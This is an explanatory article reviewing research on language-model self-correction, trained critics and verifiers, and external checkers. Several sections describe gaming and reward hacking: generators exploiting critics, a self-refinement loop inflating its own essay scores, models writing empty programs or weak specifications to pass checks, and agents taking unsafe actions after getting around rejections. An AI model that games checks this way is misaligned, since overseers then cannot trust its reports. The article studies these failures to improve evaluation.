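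The failures of Self-Refine suggest that models have difficulty choosing a fix as well as finding the error. A critic can notice that a program is slow but recommend the wrong remedy. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases from programming and mathematics in which the loop had not helped. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified where the error was, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in the remaining 6% the model mishandled good feedback when revising.

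Kamoi and colleagues used these results to set conditions for a fair test. The generator must have the best prompt and information available, and the critic must not have access to the right answer. In research published up to May 2024, they found no major study that met these conditions and showed a prompted model successfully correcting itself on general tasks. They excluded, for example, experiments in which the critic was told to remove harmful content but the generator had never been told to avoid it.

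Some tasks are exceptions because their answers are unusually easy to check. If a model is asked to name politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately, which is simpler than producing the whole list. If it is asked to write a sentence containing five given words, it can check the sentence by looking for those words. Kamoi and colleagues also found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after training on large amounts of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. They left open the possibility that better prompts could help, since most of the studies had used quite simple ones.

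### Why a request to review can spoil a right answer

The review itself must have caused GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA to fall from 75.8% to 38.1%. If a model's second answers were simply fresh attempts, it would gain about as many right answers as it lost, and its average accuracy would stay the same.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly calculated $2.50 a day and $75 in total. The researchers then told it to review the answer and find problems with it. It replied that it had made a mistake, because a pack of four lasts two days. It again calculated $2.50 a day, but multiplied that by the 15 two-day periods in the month and got $37.50. A pack does last two days, but the first answer had already accounted for that. GPT-3.5 produced a criticism because the prompt asked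 for one, then changed its answer to fit.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to how prompts shape responses. A good first prompt already draws out the model's best answer. A request for review adds no information about the problem, but the new response has to suit the request as well as the question. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because the wrong options are usually plausible. When asked what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person, GPT-3.5 first chose "puncture wound", which was correct. On review, it argued that fencers normally use blunted swords and switched to "competition", although the sword in the question was sharp.

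The model may also treat a request for review as evidence that its answer is wrong. In ordinary conversation, people tend to ask someone to recheck an answer when they suspect an error, and language models learn from text that reflects this habit. If people asked for a review after 60% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones, a model that was 90% confident should lower its confidence to 75% on receiving such a request. But in an automated loop, the request follows every answer, so it is not evidence of an error.

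More neutral wording helps in some cases. Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, which had answered 91.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly. After one round, accuracy fell to 88.0% with a prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect and asked for any serious problems. It fell to 90.0% when the prompt asked the model to determine whether the answer was correct, and to 91.0%, a difference of one question, when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. But this last prompt gave Llama 2 its worst first-round result on CommonSenseQA, a fall from 64.0% to 24.0%.

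### The 2025 benchmark

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a later and broader comparison. It introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench, with about 100 questions from each of seven collections, and tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and several from DeepSeek. The table shows average accuracy before review and the change, in percentage points, under four methods that use no outside information. RCI, whose prompts Huang and colleagues adapted, asks the model to find problems in its answer and then give a better one. CoVe has the model check the parts of its answer separately.

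| | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GPQA (science) | GSM8K | AQUA (maths) | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 80.8 | 80.0 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −5.3 |
| CoVe | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 | not reported |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 | not reported |

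Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on hard reasoning tasks. The results for Self-Refine and CoVe support this, but those for RCI closely resemble Huang and colleagues' findings. Reflexion did badly without the outside feedback it was designed for. With tools, it improved accuracy on every collection for which Tie and colleagues report a result.

The largest gains, on GPQA, call for the most caution. GPQA questions normally offer four options, so guessing would get 25% right, yet the models averaged 18.6% before review. Unless the researchers had removed the options, this suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the software read the answers. Review may have fixed that problem rather than mistakes in the models' scientific reasoning.

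The GSM8K results raise a similar doubt, because Self-Refine may have helped mainly by getting models to reason step by step. When Tie and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning, without any review, accuracy rose by 5.5 points, slightly more than with Self-Refine. That explanation doesn't work for MATH, a set of competition problems, where asking for written reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and Self-Refine raised it by 6.7.

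Tie and colleagues also found that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones over three hard collections. These rates are good, but by the break-even formula CoVe helps only if the model's first-try accuracy is below about 84%. Combining the rates for each collection with Claude's first-try accuracy gives an expected gain of almost 19 points on GPQA (32.3% first-try accuracy), but only about 0.2 points on AQUA (81.3%) and HotpotQA (88.3%).

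Review also takes more computing. On 150 MATH problems, direct answers used an average of 791 tokens (words or pieces of words) and were right 68.5% of the time. CoVe used an average of 2,019 tokens and was right 75.0% of the time. Reflexion without tools reached 72.8% in the same comparison, but in the main results it had lowered accuracy on MATH by 10.1 points. This difference again suggests that results depend heavily on the models and questions tested.

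### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models often question their own work without being asked. In their long chains of thought, they write words such as "Wait" or "But" and then look at the problem again. This could be genuine self-criticism, or the model could just be repeating itself.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after a reasoning model first arrives at an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions to mathematical problems from each of eight openly available models, ranging from small ones to DeepSeek-R1. Another language model marked every place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of these marks in a sample of 100 solutions. The researchers could then compare each answer with the next one in the same chain of thought.

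More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most of the results, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a critic should be most useful.

The 2% figure makes reflection look weaker than it is. Most first answers were right, and a critic should confirm right answers. The figure is also a share of reflections rather than problems, so if a model corrects its answer once and then confirms the new one three times, only one reflection in four counts as a correction, even though the model fixed its mistake. The figure also leaves out errors the model noticed and fixed before its first answer, and much of the useful self-criticism may happen there.

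Another experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a better idea of the repair rate. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models, as soon as it reached a first answer. The model averaged 80.9% accuracy when stopped and 84.7% when allowed to continue, so continued reflection produced a net reduction in errors of about a fifth. On the easiest collection, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.4%, a net reduction of about half.

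The result was quite different when Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review answers that were 95.5% correct. A reasoning model's own reflections seem to do little damage, perhaps because no new prompt implies that something is wrong. Their main drawback is the computing they use. Stopping at the first answer cut token use by 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. A more selective version, which predicted from the question whether further reflection was likely to help, cut token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

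Models trained to reason at length are much more accurate, although reflection changes few of their answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Better first answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points in the larger model and 7.7 in the smaller, while better reflection added only 0.3 and 0.1. They suggest that long training examples show a model several ways of solving a problem, which helps it get the problem right the first time. If they are right, frequent reflection in a chain of thought is more a sign of good training than the cause of a correct answer.

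Adding a separate critic to such a model may not help much. In CorrectBench, the methods barely changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model. They attribute this to its high initial accuracy and the self-checking it had already learned. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved on most test sets. But its initial accuracy on simple programming tasks was only 19.9%, so its first answers may have had problems with format as well as content.

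Other work also casts doubt on reflection. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) argues that an internal bias triggers overthinking in reasoning models. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures on an open-ended task. The researchers examined whether models repeat the same kind of mistake after being asked to reflect, and whether reasoning models benefit more than others. Testing open-ended work is important because most of the evidence on reflection comes from mathematics. The models that Kang and colleagues studied also date from 2025, and the frontier models of 2026 are much stronger. These newer models may reflect more effectively, or may make so few easily noticed errors that reflection has less to correct.

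### Several answers and a vote

Self-critique takes at least two extra model calls, one for feedback and one for revision. A developer could instead use those calls to generate independent answers to the same question and choose the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Kamoi and colleagues argue that anyone who recommends self-correction should compare it with an alternative that uses a similar amount of computation. They found that many studies had not done so.

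Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

| Method | Calls to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique, one round | 3 | 75.1% |
| Self-critique, two rounds | 5 | 74.7% |
| Vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Vote | 9 | 88.2% |

The two methods ran on different versions of GPT-3.5, but the versions' accuracy with a single answer differed by much too little to explain the gap (75.9% for self-critique and 76.7% for voting). The number of calls is also an inexact measure of compute, since a critic has to read the earlier answer as well as the question. When Huang and colleagues themselves compared methods at equal numbers of responses, they tested voting against debate among copies of a model, and voting was again more accurate.

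Voting works when a model's errors are scattered. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 60% of the time. The chance that at least two of three independent answers are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

With nine answers, the chance that at least five are right is about 73%. The vote can do even better if the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can win without a majority. Voting removes occasional slips, but it reinforces consistent misunderstandings. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the chance of a correct result falls to 35.2% with three answers and about 27% with nine.

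In principle, a critic could do better than voting on those consistent misunderstandings, because it can reject an answer however often the model repeats it. But it must first recognise the mistake, and a model that makes the same mistake in most of its attempts may well make it again when checking. Voting doesn't require the model to judge answers, only to produce the right one more often than any other.

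The comparison with voting is still incomplete for newer models and methods. CorrectBench reports that CoVe used about two and a half times as many tokens as a direct answer, but its token comparison doesn't include a vote. In Kang and colleagues' results for reasoning models, two full solutions from Qwen3-8B used as many tokens as almost three that stopped at the first answer. Whether a vote among the shortened attempts would beat a single full solution depends on how often they make the same mistake.

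Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Software can count how many times a model answered $75, but five essays or five replies to an unhappy customer will all be different. For tasks like these, the evidence somewhat favours refinement. Madaan and colleagues compared Self-Refine with four independent drafts from ChatGPT, and human judges preferred the refined version to all four. The comparison wasn't quite equal, since the loop can use more than four calls, and it used some of the generation prompts that Kamoi and colleagues consider too weak. Even so, the result fits the general pattern that self-critique helps most when a draft can be better or worse in several visible ways, and least when a single hidden error makes it wrong.

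## Training a model to criticise

Training can make a model a better critic, which prompting can't, but only if developers have a way to grade criticisms. This is harder than grading answers. Software can compare a sum of money with the correct figure, but no answer key exists for a remark such as "the third step doesn't follow". A critic can also identify a real fault by listing every fault it can think of. Researchers have therefore tried several training signals, including criticisms written by people, people's rankings of a model's criticisms, the correctness of the next attempt at the task, and a second critic's assessment.

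### Learning from people

The simplest approach is to train a model to imitate criticisms written by people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this with OpenAI models, using criticisms mostly of short summaries that answered a question about a passage. One criticism, for instance, was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People who read the trained model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. The model's criticisms were still much less helpful than those written by people.

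Saunders and colleagues trained models of different sizes to write summaries, judge whether a summary had any flaws, and describe a flaw. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though their summaries had fewer obvious flaws. But they could also detect flaws that they didn't state. The researchers had each model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's yes-or-no judgement or its written criticisms, with people deciding which criticisms were valid and how serious they were. The yes-or-no judgement picked better summaries, and its advantage didn't shrink in larger models.

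This suggests that the models had information about quality that their criticisms left out. The judgements might also have relied on clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style that often goes with poor summaries. Written criticisms did better than yes-or-no judgements on addition and reading comprehension, though. Even so, a developer who acts only on faults that the critic can describe may miss some errors that the critic could detect.

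Anthropic used criticism to produce training data for the generator. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model first answers a request designed to draw out harmful behaviour, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Software then asks the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and to revise the answer. The researchers wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each revision, and collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 requests. They then trained a model to give the revised answers straight away.

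In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. Its choices helped train a preference model, which predicts which answer is better. The preference model's scores then served as rewards in reinforcement learning. After training, no critic checks individual answers or blocks actions.

It isn't clear how much the written criticisms contributed. Bai and colleagues tried skipping them and asking directly for a less harmful answer. The criticisms helped smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Many of the largest model's criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. A model that already recognises harmful content may need only an instruction to remove it. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

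### Bugs inserted on purpose

People can imitate or rank criticisms only if they can recognise a good one. This is difficult with unfamiliar code, where a reader may not notice that a critic has missed the most serious bug. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues dealt with this problem for CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, by creating bugs whose locations they knew (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

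Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered program, knowing which bug a good one had to mention. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that scored well. In automated tests, a critic trained without inserted bugs performed much worse.

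One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked that a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named folder would pass. A path beginning with "/safedir-private", for example, starts with the same characters.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's in 63% of comparisons. The programs were short and inserted bugs differ from natural ones, so the results may not carry over to a large software project with bugs spread across many files.

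CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and did so much more often than people. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and invented more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 criticisms of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a criticism of three passages scores 2.0 and a criticism of five scores 1.5. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter one scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.4, the longer one scores higher, 3.5 to 3.2. A developer can therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic.

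The right setting depends on who reads the criticism. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted some of the false ones, and their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems. In an automated loop, nobody deletes the false comments, and a generator that tries to fix an imaginary bug may break a working program. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure this or test whether training on better reviews produces a better coding model.

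CriticGPT was also tested on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, a second contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing criticisms, they did so in 6% of cases. CriticGPT therefore seems to help outside programming, but the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and the contractors had read the objection before deciding.

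### Rewarding a better second attempt

Whereas CriticGPT writes comments for someone else to use, SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind, trains a model to revise its own answers without outside help (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). During training, software compares the model's first and second attempts with the correct answer, but in use the model must decide without that answer whether to change anything.

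The obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it to imitate transcripts of successful corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried several versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested them on 500 competition mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on each attempt, with repair and damage rates calculated from their figures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
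|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

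Transcripts of successful corrections begin with a wrong answer, so a model trained only on them gets no practice in leaving a right answer alone. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged made the model much less likely to turn right answers wrong, but also less likely to correct wrong ones. One version never changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Imitation also fails because the transcripts contain the original model's mistakes, and the model's mistakes change as it learns. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the trained model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

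Reinforcement learning can avoid this mismatch by having the current model produce both attempts. But it doesn't by itself teach the model to correct itself, because the model can earn the same reward by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to stop changing its answers. Both attempts became more accurate, but the difference between them didn't grow.

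SCoRe prevents this in two stages. In the first, the model earns its reward only for the second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model:

reward = r₂ − β × (change in first attempts from the original model)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to make useful changes in the second.

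The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. Leaving out a smaller penalty that keeps the model from changing too much, the total is

reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

The bonus is positive if the model corrects a wrong answer and negative if it changes a right one to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. With α = 2, for example, the rewards are as follows.

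| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Under this total reward, a model could score higher by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it than by being right twice. There is no sign that this happened on the mathematics problems, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. But rewarding visible correction can give a model a reason to make mistakes that are easy to correct.

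In one successful case, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gave the remainder of 192 as 1. On review, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, which gave 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and the correct answer of 3. The second calculation was different and easier, so the model was less likely to repeat its mistake.

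After SCoRe training, the model corrected 29 of its 200 wrong answers and spoiled 7 of its 300 right ones. If those rates stayed the same, review would help until first-attempt accuracy reached about 86%. On a programming test, a different Gemini model went from 53.7% on its first attempt to 56.7% on its second before SCoRe training, and from 52.4% to 64.6% after it.

Both stages contributed. In mathematics, accuracy rose 4.4 points between attempts with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the progress bonus. But much of the improvement over the untrained model came from better first answers. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained only to answer once reached 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher, or 13 more problems out of 500, and required another call to the model.

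The trained correction remained useful when Kumar and colleagues combined it with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, an ordinary vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions and revising each one raised it by 10.5 points. They trained only one round of revision, so these results don't show that further rounds would help.

### A critic for proofs

SCoRe needs an answer that software can check. A mathematical proof usually has no such answer, because the reasoning is what has to be judged. Even when a problem ends in a number, rewarding only the number can reinforce a faulty argument that happened to reach it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to judge proofs and then used it to train a model that writes them.

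They began with 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof received 0. The critic, which the researchers call a verifier, had to describe any faults and then predict the score. Its reward for the score was

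R_score = 1 − |predicted score − mathematician's score|.

This formula leaves a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that correctly gives it 0 earns full reward even when the faults it describes don't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a meta-verifier to check whether each reported fault was real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became

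R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported by an invented fault earns little or nothing.

After this training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores remained equally accurate. The criticisms may have improved, but the training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ratings from the meta-verifier, so those ratings aren't an independent measure of quality.

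#### Teaching the generator to judge itself

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a proof generator. The generator could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but when the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore made it write an assessment after each proof and used the reward

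R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z, the score for the self-assessment, is R_score × R_meta, where R_score now compares the generator's score for its own proof with the verifier's. The table shows the rewards if the format is correct and the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks. In practice, a self-assessment that overlooks real faults would probably get lower marks.

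| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that a bad proof is bad and nothing for claiming that it is perfect. A correct proof earns much more, so training encourages the generator to use its own criticism to fix the proof before submitting it.

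But the reward measures the accuracy of a self-assessment by its agreement with the verifier. If a proof contains an error that the verifier misses, the generator scores 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 for reporting a fatal flaw. The reward can therefore train the generator to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

Rewarding the generator for matching the verifier's score also doesn't teach it to express how unsure it is. If it estimates a 55% chance that the verifier will give its proof 1 and a 45% chance of 0, it maximises its expected reward by giving itself 1. That may be acceptable for a competition proof, but a reviewer should not approve an irreversible action because it is 55% confident.

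#### Keeping the verifier up to date

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder for the verifier to find. Shao and colleagues therefore used extra computation to label new proofs and retrained the verifier on them. The verifier produced many separate criticisms of each proof, and a vote across several meta-verification checks determined whether each criticism that reported a fault was upheld. If enough criticisms with the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was upheld, it received 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

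Repeated checking can find errors that one check would miss. If each criticism had an independent 20% chance of finding a given fault, at least one of 16 would find it about 97% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise the fault at all, the proof will enter the training data as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements when they checked, but give no figure.

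The final model could both write and judge proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 criticisms of each. It then repeatedly revised the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds, until one passed all 64 checks. This way, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own judgement. But they don't show how much of the improvement came from self-criticism and how much came from searching through very many proofs.

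*ProofVerifier* (2026) addresses a shortage of training data for such critics. Official solutions provide good proofs but no bad ones, and a critic that has seen only one model's errors may learn that model's habits. The project therefore collects proofs written by different models, using different strategies, for problems from different sources. During reinforcement learning, its verifier writes a long analysis but is rewarded only for the final verdict. This is simpler than meta-verification, but the verifier can still earn the reward by reaching a correct verdict for an invented reason. That matters more when a generator has to revise its work using the criticism than when the critic only selects the best proof.

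### When the generator learns what the critic accepts

A critic's catch rate can fall even if the critic never changes. Suppose a generator makes ten kinds of error equally often and the critic catches all but one kind, giving it a catch rate of 90%. If training rewards the generator for output the critic accepts, the nine detected kinds will become rarer. Once they have disappeared, the critic misses every remaining error, so its catch rate is zero. By then, training has removed nine-tenths of the errors. But if making the undetected error is easier than solving the problem properly, further training will make that error more common. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing better at what the score was supposed to measure.

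Bai and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained for too long against their preference model. The generator became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests and added stock reassurance, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model apparently gave such phrases high scores whether or not they suited the conversation.

Several changes seemed to help. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 when generating preference labels, so that the result depended less on the wording of any one. A model that reasoned in writing before choosing between two answers usually ended up almost certain, so they also limited its labels to probabilities between 40% and 60%. Even a clear preference then gave the generator less reason to go to extremes. They judged these changes mainly by reading the answers.

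#### Reward hacking within a conversation

Even without any training, a generator can also start to satisfy the critic at the expense of quality. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had the same model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. After five rounds, people graded the essays using the same written criteria. The experiment began with 23 human-written essays and produced 92 series of revisions from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

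With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. In the last round, people thought the essays had become worse, but the judge's scores stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where people and the judge agreed that the essays kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later fell.

Pan and colleagues then showed each essay to another copy of the judge, without the conversation that had produced the essay. This copy's scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 graded much better in a fresh context, so the problem wasn't simply that it couldn't grade essays.

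The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation the author and judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when both saw the same number of previous rounds, and it was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With only 23 essays in each condition, the gap may not have disappeared, but the result suggests that sharing a context matters more than having a long one. Pan and colleagues think the author and judge came to misread the criteria in the same way because they were the same model, but they didn't test an author and judge from different models.

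GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the scores people gave it were still rising in the later rounds, but stronger models don't always do better. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Alexander Pan (2026) studied feedback loops in which success at the stated goal brings harmful side effects. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt told the model to avoid toxic language. The problem was worse in larger models of the Claude 3 family. A more capable generator may be better at satisfying readers when the score reflects what they want, but it may also be better at exploiting a flawed score.

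Alexander Pan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as agents that used simulated tools. The agents could recover from error messages, but the more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. An agent that keeps revising its plan until a reviewer accepts it could do the same, since a rejection is also an obstacle. Developers can test for this by counting the unsafe actions an agent takes after rejections, as well as those the reviewer stops.

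#### Grading against something outside the loop

Starting a fresh context is an easy way to counter hacking within a conversation, but it doesn't help once training has adapted the generator to the critic. Retraining the critic on the generator's new errors can help, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, though someone or something still has to identify those errors. Developers can also base rewards on a result that neither model controls, when one is available.

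*$V_1$* (2026) does this for programming, training one model both to write programs and to judge them. A program earns a reward only if it passes a set of tests. The model judges a program by giving it a score between 0 and 1, which earns a reward only if it is at least 0.8 for a program that passes or at most 0.2 for one that fails. A noncommittal 0.5 earns nothing, whereas it would always earn half the maximum under a formula like DeepSeekMath-V2's R_score. Training on both tasks also made the model better at writing programs than reinforcement learning on writing alone did.

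Joint training can fail even when the labels are correct. *$V_1$* describes an "empty solution loop", in which the model writes blank or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. The model gives up the reward for solving the problem but reliably gets the reward for recognising failure. This can happen if the judging task includes pairs in which both programs are wrong, so requiring a correct program in every pair should make this strategy less rewarding.

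In mathematics, a generator can write its proof in a formal language and have software check each step. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) notes that flattery does not work on a proof checker. It also cites an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which models trained to convince a weaker verifier wrote reasoning that people found easier to check. Training against a critic can therefore also make a model's work clearer.

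With a formal checker, the weak point becomes the statement that the generator has to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model which writes its own specification can make it too weak to mean anything. For example, a model could specify only that a sorting program must return a list in order, and then write a program that always returns an empty list. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless. Someone other than the generator has to require that the output contain the original items.

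## Giving the critic evidence of its own

A critic that only rereads an answer works from the same information as the generator. If it runs a test, looks up a source or inspects a database, it can get information the generator didn't have. Suppose a program is meant to list a shop's unpaid orders. The generator and the critic may both read the code and judge it correct. But if the critic runs the program and the list includes an order that a customer paid for yesterday, it has found a mistake that reading the code didn't reveal. This helps explain why Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback.

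Some tools, called exact checkers, give a certain answer to a precisely stated question. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, checks whether the code follows the rules of its language. Other software checks formal proofs. A plan validator checks whether every action in a plan is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan reaches its goal.

Other tools, such as search and unit tests, give partial evidence, which can expose some mistakes but can't rule out the rest. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A critic can also check the current state of whatever the agent is working on, such as the files in a folder or a customer's open orders.

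A pass from an exact checker is stronger evidence than a pass from a partial one. Suppose a critic thinks a program is 90% likely to be correct, and every correct program would pass a certain test. If 30% of incorrect programs would also pass, a pass raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), or about 97%. If no incorrect program could pass, a pass raises the probability to 100%.

### Exact checkers

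*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares a model that checks itself with one that has an exact checker, on four puzzles. The model was GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison clearly shows what a checker adds. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour a network of dots so that no two linked dots have the same colour. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle in disguised wording.

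GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each puzzle, and either GPT-4 or software that checked answers exactly decided when to stop. In another version, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without feedback, and the software accepted the first correct answer. The table shows the percentage solved out of 100 puzzles of each kind.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker reports only "wrong" | Exact checker names the first error | Fresh attempts with exact checker | Vote among 15 answers |
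|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

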